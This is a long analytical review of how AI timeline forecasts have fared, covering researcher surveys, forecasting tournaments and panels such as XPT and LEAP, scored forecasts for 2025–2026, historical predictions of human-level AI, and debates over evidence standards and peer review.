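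In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to work at universities. Company researchers see unreleased models and the results of large training runs, so a survey that reaches fewer of them may miss some of the best-informed people, as well as some of those with the strongest financial reasons to be optimistic.

### Whether building AI helps people forecast it

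Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting. A specialist in medical imaging can know a great deal about why a model misreads a scan without ever having thought about when machines will outperform every surgeon. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

These researchers have a track record on smaller milestones, though nobody can check their AGI forecasts yet. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 surveys against events up to 2023. The 2016 respondents did very well. By his count, they expected six milestones too early and six too late, and missed badly only once, on the video game Angry Birds. They correctly gave 2023 as the year AI would be able to write high-school history essays.

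The 2022 respondents did much worse, despite having six more years of evidence. Here are some of the median dates from both surveys, with what had happened by the time Alexander wrote.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
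| Transcribe accented speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

Researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to take another five years to win at poker, although it had already done so in 2019. They expected five of the survey's milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT met them about three months after the survey closed. The order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks barely correlated with the order in which it did (between 0.1 and 0.2).

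Alexander counts nine milestones that came earlier than the 2022 survey predicted and none that came later. This count overstates how one-sided the errors were, because none of the survey's median dates fell before 2024, so in 2023 a milestone could be early but couldn't yet be late. A fairer test is how many milestones arrived before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance of arriving. If the forecasters were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should eventually arrive that early, and eight already had. But ChatGPT alone accounts for several of the eight, so they amount to one or two large surprises rather than eight separate ones.

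Alexander thinks the surveys differ because many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right, such as about three for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one, and fifty for a very hard one. If so, they would give similar answers whenever they were asked, and the predicted dates would move later as time passed. Between 2016 and 2022 the median date moved three years later, half as far as it would have if respondents had kept giving the same number of years. The habit didn't make forecasts less accurate in 2016, when the medium tasks really were five to ten years away, but by 2022 AI could already do some of them.

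The HLMI date fits this explanation less well. It stayed at about 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 38, much as it would if respondents had a particular year in mind.

### The mathematics forecast

The largest known error in these forecasts is on mathematics. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. That was the longest wait for any of the survey's 39 tasks. By December 2024, after another year of AI progress, the median had moved later, to about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

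In September 2026, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Respondents had expected this to take nearly thirty years, but the apparent solution came after 21 months. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the forecast was much too late even if the Navier–Stokes solution fails. In 2016, respondents expected AI to first produce theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and in 2022 they expected this in 2037.

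The survey's definition makes the forecast error slightly larger, because a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced companies could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. By that standard, solving the problem may have become feasible in late 2025, within a year of the survey.

The timing was unlucky in that companies were only beginning to expand reinforcement learning in late 2024, and it works unusually well for mathematics. Researchers may also have thought, as Todd did, that there was a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

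Bringing the HLMI date forward by 28 years to match would be a mistake, because that date depends on the last tasks to be automated, and the respondents wrongly put mathematics among them. The same respondents expected it to take 17 years from 2023 for a robot to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house. Progress in mathematics is little evidence of whether that estimate is too long. Researchers have also sometimes expected progress too soon, as with laundry and Angry Birds, though both of those assessments date from 2023.

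The miss mainly casts doubt on whether researchers know which tasks are hard. The task they ranked last in 2023 was done within three years. A forecast for HLMI is implicitly a forecast of when AI will do the hardest remaining task, and respondents have been poor at identifying that task.

The 2023 survey also asked about AI research. Respondents expected AI to be able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper in 12 years (2035) and to research and write one in 19 years (2042). Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a considerably higher bar, in 2027, so it should be clear by the end of that year which forecast was badly wrong.

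### The AAAI survey on scaling

People who doubt short timelines often cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In that survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The AAAI question is about a method and doesn't mention a date. A researcher could answer "very unlikely" because they think AGI is a century away, or because they think it needs one more invention, which will come in 2028. The survey's report listed continual learning, long-term planning and causal reasoning among the open problems, and people disagree about how soon any of them will be solved. The 2023 AI Impacts respondents put even odds on HLMI by 2047, and most of them could have given the AAAI majority's answer without contradicting themselves.

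What counts as "current approaches" also changes over time. Some would call the large-scale reinforcement learning of recent years scaling, and others a new approach. If AGI arrived in 2030 from a language model with several more such changes, both the 76% and their opponents could say they had been right.

The result counts against the argument that the trend lines will continue because companies only need to add more chips and data. Most of the researchers surveyed didn't believe in 2025 that this would be enough. The result is much weaker evidence against forecasts in which new inventions keep arriving at the pace of the past decade.

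### What the surveys are good evidence of

A survey is most reliable when it asks people about their own opinions, because answering takes no forecasting skill and no later event can prove the answers wrong. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Non-response could still distort that figure.

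AI Impacts defends its forecasts partly by arguing that the surveys disproved an earlier claim that nobody working in AI was worried about catastrophe. It also argues that policy has to rest on guesses about the future anyway, and that the stated guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than a decision-maker's unstated ones. It recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and a reason for closer study. That seems right, and it means the 2047 forecast should not be quoted as a measurement.

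The surveys also show that researchers disagree widely, and researchers seem to underestimate how much. Individual forecasts for HLMI range from a few years to more than a century. When Grace and colleagues asked people how far they differed from the typical AI researcher on the date, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, a date as early as any in *AI 2027*. Citing the survey as evidence that researchers expect a long wait is incomplete without that figure.

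Changes from one survey to the next are more informative than any single date, because the wording stays the same and its effects largely cancel out. The 13-year fall in 2023 was a real change in opinion. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets and models based on computing power also moved earlier, and they treat this agreement as further evidence. It adds some support, but less than independent forecasts would, because all of these forecasters were watching the same product launches.

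Surveys are also slow to show the direction of change. In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, the forecast date for HLMI had hardly changed in six years. It moved earlier only after the public had also seen the new systems. A survey taken now would very probably give earlier dates than the December 2024 survey, if only because of AI's results in mathematics since then, and the change would mostly reflect what AI had already done.

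## Forecasting panels and the record of past forecasts

Forecasting panels ask a chosen group to predict events whose outcomes will be clear by a set date, then score the predictions. Most researchers who answer surveys give their dates once, and nobody scores them. Several years of scored forecasts about AI now exist, but nearly all looked only a few years ahead. They are therefore a much better test of who can predict next year's benchmark scores than of who can predict when AGI will arrive.

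### How panels differ from surveys

Panel questions need a clear criterion for scoring the forecasts. "AI will be good at mathematics by 2026" is too vague to score, so a panel could instead forecast a result that anyone can look up, such as the best score at the end of that year on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with checkable answers.

Organisers also question the same panelists repeatedly, so a new answer to an old question means the panelist has changed their mind. When the forecast date moves between rounds of a survey of researchers, some of the change may come from different people replying.

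Scoring gives panelists a reason to report what they believe, since exaggerating makes a Brier score worse on average. But this doesn't work for a question about 2050, because a bonus that far away won't motivate anyone. Some organisers therefore use reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other participants will forecast. The organisers can pay out immediately, and participants have to take other people's reasoning seriously. However, reciprocal scoring rewards agreement with the group, so it can't detect a mistake that the whole group shares.

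### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or threats to humanity in general. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, joined teams and revised their answers, with prizes for written arguments that improved other people's accuracy (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

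Two questions were about timelines. One was about "advanced AI", meaning a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a hostile questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The other was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
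| Even odds of advanced AI by | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2100 | 75% | 87% |

Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question, so their figures are little more than a few people's opinions.

The answers were also inconsistent. In a follow-up survey, 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, but only 26% gave it at least even odds by 2070, two years before that period ends. The superforecasters' median chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Even these forecasters, who are unusually careful with probabilities, were inconsistent, so the difference between a 1%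 and a 3% chance of a distant event means little.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who organised the exercise, report that four months of argument between experts and superforecasters didn't materially change either group's views. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested some reasons. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Several participants also found it slow and tiring to argue in written comments, and one waited more than a week for replies. The experts weren't a neutral sample. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

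By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 25% | 7.2% |
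| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, superforecasters by more. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, when the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. So their low forecasts for AI benchmarks don't reflect a general caution about new technology.

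Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. That was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, which favored the no-change rule. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

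### The LEAP panel

The institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and is planned to last three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament, which mainly covered geopolitics.

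For most quantities, panelists give a low, a middle and a high estimate. This lets the organisers separate each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people, which a single combined curve would mix together. Each accounted for about half of the total variation. For instance, experts disagreed about how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median estimate was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

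LEAP's early results also show how easily a careful question can be misread. The survey asked panelists to forecast what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios in 2030. They forecast that 23% would choose "rapid" AI progress, but the 2025 report wrongly presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after critics including titotal objected.

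In the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. They gave an 80% chance that it arrives this century, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given only a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would confirm by 2050 that AGI exists. The definitions and many of the people differ, but superforecasters' probability appears to have roughly doubled in less than four years.

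The spring survey also asked experts to forecast METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, already close to the median forecast.

Growing from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December takes 1.2 doublings in 255 days, or about 216 days per doubling. That is slower than the 196 days in METR's fit since 2019, and much slower than the 131 days since 2023. The experts' longer forecast was slower still, with even odds that the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030. On the 196-day trend, it would reach 8 hours in August 2027. The best models may have reached 8 hours already, since the working-week horizon reported for them in autumn 2026 suggests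 an 80% horizon of about 7 to 10 hours.

### Forecasts for 2025

The fairest test so far comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, which asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the forecasters found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. They were fairly junior, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they were far from a representative sample of AI researchers.

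| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
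| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting values include the results OpenAI announced for its o3 model in December 2024. Without o3, the best FrontierMath score was 2%, so the forecast of 40% came after a large jump that the forecasters could take into account.

The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on OSWorld. It missed by 20 points on Cybench for at least two reasons. Some forecasters didn't extend the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking competitions might attract scrutiny.

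Forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate, partly because its starting figure was out of date. The $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the actual total was about $6.4 billion. The forecasters expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the figure they saw. It grew 4.8-fold from the correct one, so an up-to-date figure would have reduced the error but not eliminated it.

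### Forecasts for 2026

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review covers a wider range of forecasters and finds that their errors were more one-sided. Todd says superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts also underestimated it.

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and also grades the forecasts he made there. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but the best score passed 53% a year before then. Both of his forecasts were higher than most other panelists'. The median LEAP expert had expected 75% on FrontierMath by 2030.

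Some forecasters were closer, however. The AI Digest's readers had predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, higher than Todd's figure for a year later. The LEAP results alone might therefore make the scores seem harder to foresee than they were.

Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the old one. He also hadn't realised that, when benchmark scores are low, a rise from 10% to 20% is about as large a step as one from 2% to 4%. Anyone who expects scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each year will therefore underestimate progress until scores get close to the top.

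Some apparent forecasting errors are partly errors in the data. Most panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of work by the end of 2025, apparently another underestimate, since the figure turned out to be 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues note that the panel had seen a starting value of 2%, which a later version of the source raised to about 4.1%. If the 5.7% is on the same revised basis, AI use grew by about 40%, so the panelists, who had expected it to double, overestimated the growth even though their forecast of the level was too low.

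Revenue questions have a similar problem. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd counts $100 billion by July. But in October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. OpenAI's usual method gave about $50 billion. The $20 billion difference is twice the margin by which the two companies beat the forecast in Todd's count. It probably won't change the result, since Anthropic alone was at about $65 billion in September, but the choice of accounting method could decide a closer question.

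Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how quickly a careful estimate can go out of date. On 14 January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra went a little higher in case the recent pace was faster. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, so reaching 24 would take only one more doubling in the remaining ten months.

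In March, Cotra replaced the January guess with one of more than 100 hours, if a horizon that long could still be measured. That requires three doublings in ten months, or one every 3.3 months. The reports of a working-week horizon in the autumn suggest about 40 hours. If they are right, the January guess was too low, and the March guess will be too high unless horizons more than double again by the end of December. The new tasks make this comparison rough, but forecasters can overcorrect after underestimating the pace of progress.

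### Forecasts that came too soon, and some that held

People who run AI companies have made the boldest forecasts with specific dates. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. That was wrong by any ordinary reading, since in October 2025 the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects to a professional standard.

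Todd considers company leaders, as a group, only slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that whatever they predicted for six months' time tended to happen in six to 18 months. This is more accurate than most of the panels, but waiting up to three times as long as predicted makes a large difference to longer forecasts. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, two or three years away. Applied to the three-year forecast, the rule gives a date between the end of 2027 and the end of 2033. Todd based the rule on short forecasts, so nobody knows whether it holds over such periods.

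*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than has occurred, though the gap was smaller than its critics expected. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so it had covered about 11 to 14 months of the scenario in the sixteen months since publication. If that pace continued, an event that the scenario put at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. The scenario was too slow on at least one measure. It put the leading AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, well below Anthropic's actual figure.

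This is a good result for such a detailed scenario, even allowing for its authors' having graded it themselves. But the early chapters mostly continue existing trends. *AI 2027* is famous for its claim that AI will then take over AI research and progress will become much faster. Events up to August 2026 are only a slight test of that claim, and if the acceleration doesn't come, it would be wrong to extend the record at a constant 70% to 90%.

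Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Public concern about technology grew less than the AI Digest's readers had expected.

A prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus showed a similar split before ChatGPT had changed most people's expectations. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked at 69 resolved questions from a set commissioned in 2019. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. These errors cancelled out when Prieto pooled all the questions, so whether forecasters appear to underestimate progress depends on the mix of questions. Prieto doubts that all the measures were relevant, since the computing questions included supercomputers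 that mostly run scientific simulations.

The ranges were often too narrow as well. When a Metaculus forecast was too high, the true value usually fell below the bottom tenth of the predicted range. Carlini (2025), a security researcher, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer to each of 30 questions about AI, such as how well it would rank in a programming contest by 2027. Readers could have made certain of being right by answering "between 0% and 100%", but their ranges overlapped so little that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened.

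### Older predictions of human-level AI

Older forecasts, by contrast, have a reputation for being too early. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Many put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which they were made, and experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking, guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40.

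But people often exaggerate how foolish the early predictions were. Muehlhauser (2016), in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, checked the original texts. Simon's best-known forecast, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as face-to-face services and manual work in rough surroundings. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting machines to reach average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky said the reporter had made up the quote, and the article contained enough other errors to make that believable.

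Opinion at the time was also divided. In the 1972 poll of computer scientists, 42% correctly thought machines were more than 50 years from adult human intelligence, while the other 59% expected it sooner (the figures are rounded).

Muehlhauser found that the worst overoptimism came between 1956 and about 1973. After that, few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. About 70% of the predictions in one widely used collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one person's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The history therefore contains far fewer independent failures than missed dates.

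The record of early AI forecasts still gives a reason for caution. The early researchers were experts watching real and rapid progress, and some of them thought that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Programs eventually played great chess, but they lacked the general ability those researchers had associated with it.

### Whether the recent errors support short timelines

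Todd's review only partly supports the argument that, because forecasters have underestimated progress for years, the people with the earliest AGI dates are probably right. Forecasters underestimated benchmarks in the Metaculus questions from 2019, in the 2022 tournament and again on LEAP, so this isn't a single unlucky year. Anyone whose AGI date depended on slow benchmark progress should bring it forward. For example, a LEAP expert who expected 8-hour horizons in 2030 and sees them in 2026 has one less reason to expect a long wait.

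The size of the change depends on which forecasts people have scored. A forecast for 2030 can prove too slow by 2026 but can't prove too fast until 2030, as with the milestones in the 2022 survey of researchers. Todd published in October 2026, so his own high forecast of $225 billion in revenue for that year was still open, while the benchmark forecasts that AI had overtaken were already settled. Epoch AI's review avoids this problem because every question had the same closing date, and its benchmark results were more mixed. The comparison isn't clean, because the AI Digest's readers also expected faster progress than most people.

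The record of past forecasts also depends on what people choose to write about. A forecast that was wrong by a factor of three is more interesting to write about than one that was roughly right. Benchmark questions make up a large share of the record because they are easy to settle.

Another problem is that the same surprise can be counted several times. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave each of the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If they amount to one surprise, they favour the experts by only 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. The truth is somewhere in between, probably nearer the lower end, because better language models caused all four. The high scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks are related in the same way, because reinforcement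 learning on checkable problems helps with all of them.

The evidence is even weaker if people with different timelines expected the same benchmark results. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Much of their disagreement is about how much closer benchmark progress brings AI to doing people's jobs, so both could expect the same scores and still forecast AGI decades apart. Among the AI Digest's forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 did predict higher scores, but those with later dates were very slightly more accurate overall, by a margin that could easily be chance.

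Suppose someone gives short timelines a 20% chance, and thinks the recent benchmark results were twice as likely if short timelines are right as if they are wrong. That person should raise their estimate to 33%. If the results were equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 20%, however surprising the scores were.

Revenue is harder to dismiss for people who expect advanced AI to arrive late, because customers were paying for the models. Even the AI Digest's unusually optimistic readers underestimated it by almost half. But revenue can grow quickly while AI handles a limited range of work, and the forecasters who underestimated revenue were right about GDP.

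### From two years to several decades

Nobody has shown that people who forecast well over one or two years also forecast well over thirty. Superforecasters earned the title mostly on questions that closed within about two years. Prieto found no clear loss of accuracy between questions less than a year ahead and those about two years ahead. That is encouraging, but the range is very short. Hadshar also points out that there is little evidence that superforecasters' advantage carries over to technical subjects or to events unlike anything in the past, and AGI would be both.

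In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks from AI or anything else. If the more accurate short-range forecasters had shared a view of these risks, that would have been a reason to trust it. This result concerns catastrophe rather than arrival dates, for which there is no comparable result.

Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the far future but not for the next few years. They and the less worried participants broadly agreed about the near term, which is another reason why short-range scores can't show whose long-range forecasts are right. The organisers suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when no result will prove them wrong.

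The institute plans to compare the same participants' accuracy on questions that close in 2024, 2030 and 2050. One of the 2030 questions is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups gave that outcome a probability above 90%.

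## How timeline forecasts affect standards of argument and research agendas

Critics of timeline forecasts question their accuracy, but they also think the forecasts have made weak arguments respectable, drawn researchers towards too few questions, and encouraged companies and governments to race to build advanced AI. These complaints would matter even if an early date proved right, because people act on forecasts years before anyone can check them.

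### What counts as evidence

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many recent forecasts of early AGI have no evidence by the standard of evidence-based policy. That standard requires rigorous studies that other studies have backed up, rather than intuitions and anecdotes.

One post criticizes the use of stories as arguments. A scenario seems likely when each event follows naturally from the last, but another writer can make a different ending seem just as natural. Readers can also draw opposite lessons from the same story. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe alchemists who keep trying to make gold although their king will kill anyone who fails. The post's author took the gold to mean godlike AI and read the parable as a story about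 companies attempting the impossible, but Yudkowsky and Soares meant the gold to represent alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

The post also warns against trusting improvised models, which it compares to the budgets for railway projects in its author's home city. Supporters and opponents each adjust the assumptions, such as how many drivers will switch to trains, until the spreadsheet supports their position. Ordinary citizens can't spot the faults, so the post advises them to be very sceptical of any model without academic consensus behind it. It says that the *AI 2027* model rests on intuition in the same way, though it doesn't accuse the team of bad faith.

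The year in that scenario shows that a story's dates can differ from its authors' own forecast. In a comment on Toby Ord's essay *Broad timelines* (2026), one of the scenario's authors explains that 2027 was Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. Kokotajlo later moved his median to 2028, but the draft was nearly finished and changing the year would have taken a lot of work.

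A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post replied that there is evidence for short timelines, including METR's measurements and benchmark scores, and that the dispute is over how strong it is. The commenter compared this evidence to animal experiments, which count as evidence even though they don't exactly reproduce human disease. The commenter added that keeping current policy is also a decision, and that weak evidence doesn't justify waiting any more than it justifies acting.

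If AGI arrives, it will also arrive only once, so nobody can run trials beforehand. The philosopher Ord compares officials who choose whichever timeline suits them to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If experts give a 20% chance of an eruption next year, the mayor can't plan as if there won't be one just because that is more likely.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a bar for evidence can lead governments to systematically neglect certain risks, and they cite earlier debates over tobacco and fossil fuels. These cases support only part of the argument, because scientists had already measured the harm from smoking when the industry was asking for more proof, while there is no comparable body of studies on when AGI will arrive.

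"No evidence" is therefore too strong, but the post has a better objection, which it calls evidence mismatch: using good evidence for one claim to support another. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* offers policymakers a simple way to check for this, which is to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. METR's data match a claim about longer software tasks, but not one about replacing office workers.

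The evidence a forecast needs also depends on how it is used. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A scenario only has to be plausible and serious to be worth planning for, and *AI 2027* meets that standard much more easily than it supports a specific arrival date. Even the sceptical post accepts some preparation of this kind. Its author is from Finland, where the government keeps essential services ready for unknown crises, and thinks such plans should cover hypothetical AI threats. The author wants stronger evidence, though, before anyone takes drastic action on AI specifically.

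### Publishing without review

Sarma and colleagues found that most of the forecasting literature appears on blogs, forums and research groups' own websites. Peer review at a journal might have caught some of the errors.

Journals are slow, though, and the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was not published in one until October 2025. While Sarma and colleagues were writing their review, four AI companies released major new models within 25 days. Formal checks can also miss errors. RAND's review went through the organisation's quality process and still gave the wrong definition of high-level machine intelligence at one point.

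Someone who has reviewed papers for computer science conferences writes in the Effective Altruism Forum post that review mostly removes the worst ones. The reviewer thinks the real test comes after publication, when other researchers build on a study or find fault with it, and would like another group to repeat METR's study with better methods. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis partly does this, but it used METR's tasks and human completion times, so it couldn't show whether a different set of tasks would give the same trend.

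Public criticism has sometimes exposed problems in forecasting work quickly. Peter Johnson and titotal found serious faults in the *AI 2027* timelines model within three months. Critics also got the Forecasting Research Institute to correct a misleading figure about rapid AI progress.

Public criticism worked much less well for Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, whose critics mostly overlooked its low estimate of algorithmic progress. A bug is easy to demonstrate by running the code, but a wrong input that looks reasonable can go unnoticed for years. A journal's reviewers might also have missed the low estimate.

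Careful readers can find some problems in a forecast by checking it against its sources. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, citing several earlier forecasts. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* fitted curves to those sources, separately and together. Depending on the source and the curve, the chance came out between 8% and 25% by 2036, and between 11% and 42% by 2060. The analysis concludes that Karnofsky's figures are broadly in line with the sources, although his 50% is higher than any of its own results for 2060. It calls for an explanation of how he got from the sources to his numbers, which a journal reviewer probably would have requested too.

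Open criticism also depends on attention, and forecasts less famous than *AI 2027* may not receive any such criticism. Sarma and colleagues therefore want funders to pay for scrutiny, including rival models with different structures, attempts to reproduce influential models, and teams that look for the conditions under which a forecast fails.

### Ten forecasters and one chart

Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence when they relied on the same source. Suppose ten people say AGI will arrive by 2030, and each would be twice as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. A listener who starts at 10% and treats the ten opinions as independent will double the odds ten times and end up above 99%. But if all ten got the date from one chart, their opinions count as one, so the listener should double the odds only once and end up at about 18%.

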